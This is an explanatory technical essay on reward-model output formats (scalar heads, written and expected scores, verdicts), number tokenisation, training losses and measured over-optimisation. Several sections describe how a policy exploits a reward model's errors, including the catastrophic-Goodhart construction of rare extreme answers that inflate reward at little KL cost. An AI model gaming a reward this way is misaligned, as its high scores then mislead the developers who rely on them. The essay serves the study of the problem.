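# Scalar and text-generated reward scores, and how each is over-optimised

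## What reward models output and how over-optimisation is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs so that training can push that model towards higher-scoring ones. Developers of language models rely on reward models to judge qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. Most reward models are themselves language models. The older and still more common design adds a layer that outputs a single number. A newer design keeps the language model's structure unchanged, prompts it to judge an answer, and takes the score from the text it generates. Both kinds of score are imperfect measures of what people want, and a model that trains on one for long enough produces answers that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimisation. Whether the score comes from an added layer or from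 generated text may affect how soon over-optimisation starts and how severe it becomes.

### Training a policy on a reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Here, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

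The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does change the weights. It makes the tokens of an answer more probable when the answer scored better than expected and less probable when it scored worse, and it limits how far one update can go. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used PPO at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score, so that the full reward was

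R = r − β · log(probability of the summary under the policy / its probability under the starting model).

The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into summaries unlike any that the reward model saw in its own training.

PPO needs a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it, a considerable saving because the critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The result is the advantage:

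Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Four answers with rewards 6, 7, 7 and 8 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes answers above the group mean more probable and answers below it less probable. Adding ten to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in groups with little variation. If one answer in eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 2.6. If four are correct, each of those has an advantage of 1.

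Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Its update does not use a score. In online DPO, the current policy generates both answers during training and a reward model picks the better one.

These methods use different amounts of the information in a reward model's scores. Best-of-n and online DPO use only the order of the answers. PPO also uses the size of the score, and GRPO uses its size relative to the spread within the group. A score format that blurs small differences or stretches some parts of the scale can therefore affect one method a good deal and another hardly at all.

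### The output formats

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers at each position in each layer. The list at the last position in the last layer is the final hidden state, h. An output layer then computes one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities, p. A reward can come from h, from p, or from a token sampled from p. The table applies each option to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the answer "A sponge". The rewards are invented for illustration, and written scores run from 1 to 9 so that each is a single digit.

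| Format | Reward | For "A sponge" | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | r = w·h | 2.3 | any real number |
| Written score | r = the number k that the model writes | 8 | 1, 2, …, 9 |
| Expected score | r = sum of k · p(k) over all k | 8.1 | anything from 1 to 9 |
| Verdict probability | r = p("yes") | 0.85 | 0 to 1 |
| Pairwise verdict | r = 1 if the model writes "A", 0 if it writes "B" | 1, against "A bucket" | 0 or 1, sometimes ½ for a tie |

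A scalar reward model has an added output layer, the scalar head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum, w·h, is the reward. According to Lambert, the head is usually applied to the hidden state at the last non-padding token of the answer, when the model has processed the whole text.

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on one, so most training data for scalar heads consists of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects comparisons with scores. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to the first strength divided by the sum of both. Write each strength as e to the power of a score r, and the probability becomes

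P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function. The training loss for one comparison is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer).

Suppose the labeller chose "A sponge", with a score of 2.3, over "A bucket", with 0.9. The difference of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.80 that the labeller prefers "A sponge", and a loss of 0.22. Training lowers the loss by pushing the two scores further apart. The loss depends only on the difference, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself, and scores of 102.3 and 100.9 would give the same loss. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their finished model's scores so that human reference summaries averaged zero.

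A plain comparison also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. Meta recovered some of this information in Llama 2 by training the reward model with a margin, which requires a larger score gap between two answers when the labeller saw a larger gap in quality. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the models grew.

Where labellers gave ratings, the same head can learn by regression. The loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the label, (r − s)². If the label for "A sponge" is 9 and the head outputs 7.5, the loss is 2.25. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the typical choice for absolute ratings. Regression ties the score to the labellers' scale, but a linear head can still output 11 on a scale that ends at 9.

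Generative reward models keep the language model's vocabulary and give their judgement in tokens. In the written-score format, developers prompt the model for a rating, the model writes "8", and a short program parses the digit into a number. Because the software samples the token, the same answer can get 8 one time and 9 the next. Lambert mentions the common remedy, sampling at temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token. Developers can use an existing language model without further training, or train it on labelled ratings with cross-entropy, the ordinary language-model loss. This loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the label is 9 and the model gives "9" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20, regardless of how the remaining 0.7 is spread over the other digits.

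The expected score uses the same model and prompt but is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each digit. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to "7", 0.5 to "8" and 0.3 to "9". The most probable digit is 8, while the weighted average is 7 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.1. A second answer, with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the same digits, would also get a written 8 but an expected score of 8.3. The expected score can therefore rank two answers that get the same written digit. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, and sampling it again may change them.

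A verdict-probability reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues describe GenRM, a verifier for mathematics answers that checks a solution step by step in text and then takes its reward from the probability of a keyword such as "yes".

This format is similar to the scalar head. Each token's logit is the product of h with a row of learned weights in the output layer (some models add a constant). The log of the ratio p("yes") / p("no") is the difference between two logits, which equals w·h if w is the "yes" row minus the "no" row. A model that answers yes or no immediately therefore already contains a scalar head, with weights that come from language training. Lambert recounts that OpenAI's 2021 verifiers for grade-school mathematics used a similar scalar head, which applied one gain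 and one bias to the logits of the language model's existing output layer.

Pairwise verdicts need two answers in one prompt. In the best-known template, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the model is instructed to ignore the order of the answers and to give a short explanation followed by a letter, A or B for the better assistant or C for a tie. Online DPO can use these verdicts directly, but PPO and GRPO need one number per answer. A developer can get that number by comparing every answer in a group with every other and taking each answer's share of wins. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

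Some models mix the designs, usually with two heads, one that writes a critique and one that outputs a number. Wu (2025) calls these models semi-scalar in *Sailing by the Stars*. Liu and colleagues give CLoud as an example.

Reports differ on which format judges best. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that in some reasoning tasks generative models typically beat scalar models built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several answers. The two accounts cover different tasks and may both be right. Both mostly concern accuracy on answers collected beforehand, and Liu and colleagues caution that such accuracy may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A policy in training keeps producing new answers and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

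### Proxy and gold scores

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed over-optimisation with human judges. They trained summarisation policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the model's scores became inversely related to the labellers' preferences.

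Their later reward models were also worse than people at recognising improvements that shortened a summary. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policies came to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their win rate against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points.

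Human comparisons are too expensive for plotting whole curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), also from OpenAI, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a design that has shaped later work on the subject. This model scored pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons. The team used these to train much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both the small model (the proxy) and the large one (the gold evaluator). Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls.

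The riddle about the sponge comes from the paper's appendix, which shows how the selected answer changes as n grows, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. A single sample gave a rambling answer about mussels, with a proxy score of −0.19 and a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 and 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55, so the gold model also rated it above "A sponge". Scores for single questions are noisy, and only averages over many questions give smooth curves. The gold model is itself a reward model, and the design measures only the gap between it and the proxy, so any difference between the gold model's scores and people's judgments is left out.

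On the horizontal axis, the team plotted the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one as a measure of how hard they had optimised. This is the average, over answers from the optimised policy, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. It is measured in nats, with one nat corresponding to a typical factor of about 2.7. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

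With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the averages:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss; both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a proxy's gold score peaks at best-of-32 (2.5 nats), this formula implies that the whole gain is lost at best-of-60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning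 formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the methods. The methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reaches a somewhat higher gold peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their settings.

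Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps. Independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold score but could not cause a decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, but with equal variances each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of gold on average. Gao and colleagues did not think that their models, from the GPT-3 family, were capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

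More training data for the proxy gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for it. Below about 2,000 comparisons their proxies were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula. The best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

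where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A policy confined near its starting point cannot use a better proxy, and a policy free to roam gains nothing from its freedom once the information in the comparisons runs out. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log M. Doubling the data then pays for only about 0.7 nats of further optimisation.

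They proved the bound for an idealised model with normally distributed rewards and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score, plain log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Statistical tests could not separate the first two for that proxy, but favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons always meant adding prompts, and the result concerns broader data rather than more labels on the same prompts. Instead of training a policy, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates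 the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

The proxy reward models in both studies had scalar heads, so the curves describe over-optimisation only for scalar scores. The same method can be used to measure it in other formats.

### What changes along with the format

When a developer replaces a scalar reward model with a generative one, four properties usually change together. The training loss changes from Bradley-Terry or squared error to cross-entropy on tokens, or there is no task-specific training at all. The range of the score changes from unbounded to a closed scale, such as 1 to 9. The score also goes from practically continuous to a handful of values, so ties become common. Finally, a generative model can write out its reasoning before it gives the score, which a plain scalar head cannot do.

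Experiments can separate these properties, at least in part. Using the expected score instead of the written digit, with the same model and prompt, makes the score finer without changing the loss, range or reasoning. Replacing Bradley-Terry with regression keeps the same head but changes the loss, and therefore the scale of the scores. Generating a critique before applying a scalar head, as in CLoud, adds reasoning and keeps the score continuous. Comparing a ready-made scalar model with a ready-made judge changes all four properties at once, and often the base model and training data too, so any of these could cause a difference in their gold curves.

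## How numbers become tokens and what the training loss ignores

A language model's vocabulary lists "8" as an entry, just as it lists a word like "sponge". The format does not place "8" between "7" and "9", and a score such as 10 may not have its own entry. Developers who take a reward from text therefore depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and on a training loss designed for words.

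### How tokenisers split numbers

Before training a model, developers choose how its tokeniser splits numbers. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, describes the main options. The simplest makes every digit a token. Another cuts a run of digits into groups of three. Looser rules leave the grouping to the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, so common numbers become single tokens and rare ones are split into several. Even a group of three can be split further if the vocabulary has no token for it. In an example from *TokSuite*, the tokeniser cuts 12345 into 123 and 45 but has no token for 123, so it produces "1", "23" and "45".

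*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, as PaLM and the early Llama models did, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Gemma 2 also uses single digits, according to *Benford's Curse* (2025). Decimal points usually get their own token. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits decimals mostly character by character, while Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of up to three digits on each side of a separate point.

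| Rule | Examples | 10 | 100 | 3.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Qwen3, Gemma 2 | 1 · 0 | 1 · 0 · 0 | 3 · . · 8 · 5 |
| Groups of up to three | Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 | 10 | 100 | 3 · . · 85 |

Outsiders have to infer how closed models split numbers into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) did this for two Claude models by extending a number one digit at a time and recording the token count returned by the provider's interface. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it, which fits groups of three from the left. The provider calls these counts estimates, so the evidence is indirect.

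The rule for splitting numbers can also change within a model family. Llama switched from single digits to groups of digits between its second and third generations. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists a Phi model that splits 10 into digits, but *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports that Phi-4 keeps it whole. Developers therefore need to check how the exact model they use as a judge splits numbers.

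Most research on these rules concerns arithmetic. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 calculated much better when commas forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Reward scores are too short for the direction to matter much. It matters more whether every score on the scale is a single token.

### When "10" is two tokens

Suppose a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, its tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, and it gives 9 and 10 a probability of 0.5 each. The expected score is 9.5. But "10" starts with "1", so the judge's first-token probabilities are 0.5 for "9" and 0.5 for "1". Software that averages over the first token alone calculates 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, a lower score than it would give an answer that the judge rates 6 with probability 1.

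The error grows as the answer improves:

| Probability of 9 | Probability of 10 | True expected score | First-token reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) came close to making this mistake. It used a Qwen2.5-72B model to rate the coherence of answers from 0 to 100, and discarded answers below a minimum score. A check before scoring showed that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit. Averaging over the first token would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8, and the filter would have discarded every answer without an error message. The team instead forced the judge to write its score in a fixed format and parsed the whole number. The resulting scores were coarse because the judge mostly wrote round numbers. *Not All Misalignment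 Is Alike* (2026) does average scores from 0 to 100 over the first token, which is correct if the judge's tokeniser has a single token for each score.

With a tokeniser that splits digits, the correct calculation multiplies along the number:

p(10) = p("1") × p("0" after "1").

The score 1 gets the rest of the probability of "1", which covers the cases where the number ends there. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) applies this rule to numbers in Qwen by adding the log probabilities of their tokens, a step that Llama does not need. Li and Wagle put a closing bracket after each number, so that neither "1]" nor "10]" is the beginning of the other. Developers can also avoid the problem by ending the scale at 9.

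Reading the whole number corrects the reward, but the first token shared by 1 and 10 may still affect what the model learns. Li and Wagle fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on multiple-choice questions with numbered options, then tested it on 658 questions with ten options. The model chose option 10 on 45 questions before training and on 24 to 32 afterwards, depending on the strength of the penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With the strongest penalty, choices of option 1 rose from 123 to 147. They leave the cause open and suggest repeating the test with a tokeniser that keeps 10 whole. The numbers in their test were option labels, and nobody has shown that a judge trained on ratings also becomes less likely to write 10.

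Decimal scores have the same weakness at every whole number. If a judge gives 3.9 and 4.0 a probability of 0.5 each, the expected score is 3.95, but the average of the first digit is 3.5. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) add in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* that different tokenisers can split the same decimal differently, which makes the first-token probability a noisy guide to the score. Whole-number scores avoid the splitting but lose detail, because two proof steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 would both be written as 4.

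### What cross-entropy ignores

Suppose the correct score is 5 and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6. The table compares two ways of distributing the other 0.4.

| Remaining 0.4 on | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error of expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −log 0.6 = 0.51 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −log 0.6 = 0.51 | 3.4 | 2.56 |

The loss is the same because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. The update doesn't depend on how far a wrong number is from the correct one either. Cross-entropy lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to that token's probability, so it pushes down "4" in the first case exactly as strongly as "1" in the second. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, make the same point about writing 4 or 7 in place of 3. Their loss is one of several that add a penalty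 for distance.

Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) raised this objection before language models were used as judges. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, they argued that a fixed list of number tokens ignores the smoothness of quantities such as height. They had a small model predict a continuous probability curve over numbers instead, and compared it with token-based and digit-by-digit models. Relative to the next-best method, it reduced the mean percentage error by 18% on clinical records and 54% on scientific papers. However, its median percentage error on the scientific papers was 90%, compared with 52% for the digit-by-digit model, so the gain there came from avoiding very large errors.

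Ordinary decoding also ignores the distance between numbers. *TRACT* (2025) recounts an argument by Lukasik and colleagues that writing the most probable number is the right choice if only exact matches count. If a judge gives a probability of 0.4 to a score of 9, 0.3 to 5 and 0.3 to 4, it writes 9, but the best choice for squared error is the expected score, 6.3.

### Digits as parts of one number

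When a score spans several tokens, the number of wrong tokens may also fail to reflect the size of the error. If the correct score is 3.9, "4.0" has two wrong tokens but is off by only 0.1, while "3.1" has one wrong token but is off by 0.8. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) note that whole numbers have the same problem under a single-digit tokeniser, where 101 and 200 each have one wrong token if the target is 100.

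Whether the closer number has the larger loss depends on the model. During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens regardless of what it would have written. A model that predicts each position separately might give its preferred token a probability of 0.8 and the correct one 0.1 whenever the two differ. If it leans towards "4", "." and "0", its cross-entropy loss on 3.9 is −log 0.1 − log 0.8 − log 0.1 = 4.8. If it leans towards "3", "." and "1", the loss is only 2.7, even though 3.1 is the worse estimate.

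By contrast, a model that treats the digits as one number might favour 4.0, but after receiving "3." it would predict a 9, because 3.9 is the closest number still available. The token losses add up to minus the log of the whole string's probability. If the target is 3.9, a model that gives 0.5 each to 3.9 and 4.0 therefore has a loss of 0.69, and so does one that gives 0.5 each to 3.9 and 3.1, though their expected scores are 3.95 and 3.5. For such models, the loss does not depend on distance, but it is no longer lower for the worse estimate.

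Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Next Token Is Enough*, tested which description fits. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to write quality scores for photographs. Its tokeniser splits 3.99 into four tokens. At each digit position, they averaged the possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. They multiplied each average by its place value (1, 0.1 or 0.01), added the results, and took the squared difference from the correct score. They then repeated the calculation with the correct digits removed. If a model has learned that 3 lies between 2 and 4, most of its remaining probability should be on 2 and 4 when 3 is removed, and the result should still be close to the correct score.

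They trained one copy from scratch and fine-tuned another that had already been through large-scale training. The values are averages over the first and last 100 training steps.

| Training | Cross-entropy | Error of averaged digits | Error without the correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5.91 → 0.51 | 2.16 → 2.29 | 3.19 → 3.08 |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | 1.42 → 0.38 | 1.43 → 0.24 | 1.96 → 0.71 |

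When the model was trained from scratch, cross-entropy fell by 91% but the numerical error did not improve. In the pretrained model, all three measures fell together. Li and colleagues conclude that a naive model memorises tokens at separate positions, and that extensive pretraining leads a model to handle a score as a whole.

The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The answers also contained fixed wording ("The score of this image is"), and if the cross-entropy covers those words, a model could lower it considerably without learning anything about digits. A model trained from scratch on these photographs may also never have learned to recognise what was in them, and its scores would then be poor under any loss. The error measure is also imperfect around whole numbers. If the correct score is 3.9 and a model gives 3.9 and 4.0 a probability of 0.5 each, its average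 first digit is 3.5 and its second digit after "3." is 9. The measure adds 3.5 and 0.9 to get 4.4, although the expected score is 3.95. This flaw makes a sensible model look worse, so it cannot explain the pretrained model's good result.

Li and colleagues also compared the written score with a regression head trained with squared error, whose output a sigmoid kept within a fixed range. After two passes through the data, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.939 for the written scores and 0.882 for the head's scores. The head reached 0.908 after six passes. They suggest that the head needs more training because its objective differs from the one the model was originally trained on. The comparison covers only one model and one head design, but it shows that a loss that ignores how far a predicted number is from the correct one can still produce better scores.

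Adding decimal places to the scores improved the rank correlation on only one of two datasets. On AVA, a collection of photographs with aesthetic ratings, the correlation was 0.712 with whole-number scores, 0.806 with one decimal place and 0.808 with two. On KonIQ-10k, which covers technical quality, it was about 0.94 in all three cases.

Qwen2-VL-7B was a favourable choice for these tests because it already sorts numbers well. When Li and colleagues asked several models to sort ten random decimals, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.968 for accuracy, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 0.075. A judge built on a model that cannot order numbers may gain much less from its pretraining.

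Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, found only weak numerical order inside language models. They fed in single digits, recorded the final hidden state for each, and measured how similar the states were. The state for 0 was closer to the state for 8 than to the state for 1. They point out that digits are also used as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and argue against building numerical distance into the loss. But they tested digits without context, and a digit after "The score of this image is" may have a quite different hidden state, so their result does not contradict Li and colleagues' findings.

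### What enough data can recover

The example with a correct score of 5 used a single label, and this makes cross-entropy look worse than it is. Suppose many labellers rate similar answers, and 60% of them choose 5 while 40% choose 4. With q for the labellers' proportions and p for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

−(sum of q(k) · log p(k) over all scores k).

This loss is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. If 60% of the labels are 5 and 40% are 4, a model that gives 0.6 to 5 and 0.4 to 4 has an average loss of 0.67. If it gives 0.6 to 5, 0.01 to 4 and 0.39 to 1, its loss rises to 2.15, because it now gives almost no probability to a score that four labels in ten have. The loss ignores the distance between scores, but the labels reflect it, because people who disagree about an answer usually choose neighbouring scores.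 The same reasoning applies to scores with several tokens, because the token losses add up to the loss for the whole string.

With unlimited data, cross-entropy gives the same expected score as regression. *REAL* (2026) proves that squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, which is 4.6 here. The expected score under the model's recovered probabilities is also 4.6. Cross-entropy also preserves information that regression discards. An answer that half the labellers rate 1 and half rate 9 has the same average as one that everybody rates 5, but a different distribution.

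Existing judges' probabilities carry useful information beyond the most probable verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared that verdict with the probability-weighted average, using models not specially trained for the purpose. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Averaging would reduce accuracy more often if the remaining probability were spread across scores without regard to their value.

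Real training data are limited, so a model's probabilities can be slightly wrong, and small errors can change the expected score by very different amounts. Suppose labellers split evenly between 8 and 9, and the model gives 0.6 to 8 and 0.4 to 9. The average loss is only 0.02 above its minimum, and the expected score is off by 0.1. If labellers instead split evenly between 1 and 9, and the model gives 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 9, the loss is again 0.02 above its minimum, but the expected score is off by 0.8. A developer watching the loss could not tell the two cases apart. *TRACT* reports that expected scores from a model trained with cross-entropy can have a high regression error.

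A finer scale makes the shortage worse. If every score from 0 to 100 has its own token, a label of 85 directly raises the probability of only one of the 101 categories. It makes 84 more likely only if the model has already learned that the two scores are similar. Judges without task-specific training have a different problem, because cross-entropy has fitted them to how often numbers occur in general text. According to *Benford's Curse*, that distribution is heavily skewed towards small leading digits, and it need not resemble the distribution of fair ratings.

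The guarantee also applies only to answers like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues attributed falling gold scores mainly to answers unlike those, which a policy keeps producing during training. On such answers, neither cross-entropy nor squared error ensures that a model's scoring errors will be small, though squared error does train the model to avoid large errors on the answers it has seen.

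### What Bradley-Terry margins mean

A scalar head always puts answers in a single order, which digit tokens do not do by themselves. Its loss determines whether it also preserves the distances between ratings. Squared error trains the head to match scores on the labellers' scale, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives it no target score to match.

Bradley-Terry training also uses a cross-entropy loss, but with two outcomes instead of nine or ten. With enough repeated comparisons, it recovers the probability that labellers prefer one answer to another, and the margin between the two scores becomes the log of the odds. The margin measures how much labellers agree, which may differ from how much better the answer is. For example, correcting one obvious typo gives a margin of 4.6 if 99% of labellers prefer the corrected answer, while a much deeper but controversial improvement gives a margin of 0.2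 if only 55% prefer it.

Margins are also meaningful only among answers to the same prompt. A riddle and a summary that both score 2.3 are not necessarily equally good, because the loss never compares them. The model uses the same weights for both prompts, which may keep their scores roughly aligned, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, and then the size of the margin may have no natural limit. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, larger margins always reduce the loss:

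| Margin | Loss on a correctly ranked pair |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 2.8 | 0.06 |
| 5.6 | 0.004 |

Doubling all the weights in the scalar head doubles every margin, so the loss can keep falling while the ranking stays the same. Developers limit the margins by stopping training early or penalising large weights, and contradictory labels for similar answers also limit them. The final scale of the rewards therefore depends partly on the developers' choices. GRPO removes any uniform scaling of the rewards when it divides by the group's standard deviation. With PPO and a fixed KL penalty, doubling every reward changes the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving β, so the policy can move further from its starting point for the same improvement in ranking.

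## What a policy can exploit in each kind of score

What a policy can gain from a reward model's mistakes depends on the score's range, how finely it is graded, and how much it varies when the same response is scored again. Most of the consequences can be worked out with arithmetic, but they are only predictions until someone tests them by training a policy.

### How much one misjudged answer can gain

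Suppose a scalar reward model gives ordinary answers a score of about 2 and one strange answer a score of 1,000. A policy can then raise its average reward by about 10 by writing the strange answer once in a hundred attempts and otherwise behaving as before. The KL penalty is meant to offset this gain, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when it fails to do so.

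They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare among the starting policy's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(ax) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0.

Heavy-tailed distributions include power laws but not normal distributions. The theorem applies to a reward that is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean under the starting policy. For any target M and any KL budget ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε.

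The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t. Each of them earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table gives exact values for c = 10 and two example tails.

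| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if P(U > t) = e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 with the power law and by 10 with the exponential. Under the power law, the policy can get the same gain with smaller and smaller changes to its overall distribution by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. In the last row, 99.99% of its answers come from the same distribution as before, so their true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

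The theorem needs few assumptions. For language models, it requires that adding a token has a predictable effect on the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that the errors are independent of quality. However, it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. A model with a limited context window can also produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem's practical relevance therefore depends on whether the reward looks heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach.

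For light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence provably allows only a small gain in reward. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Their measurements mostly indicate light tails. The scores that Starling 7B, a scalar reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings with an adversarial method. A policy that wrote the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

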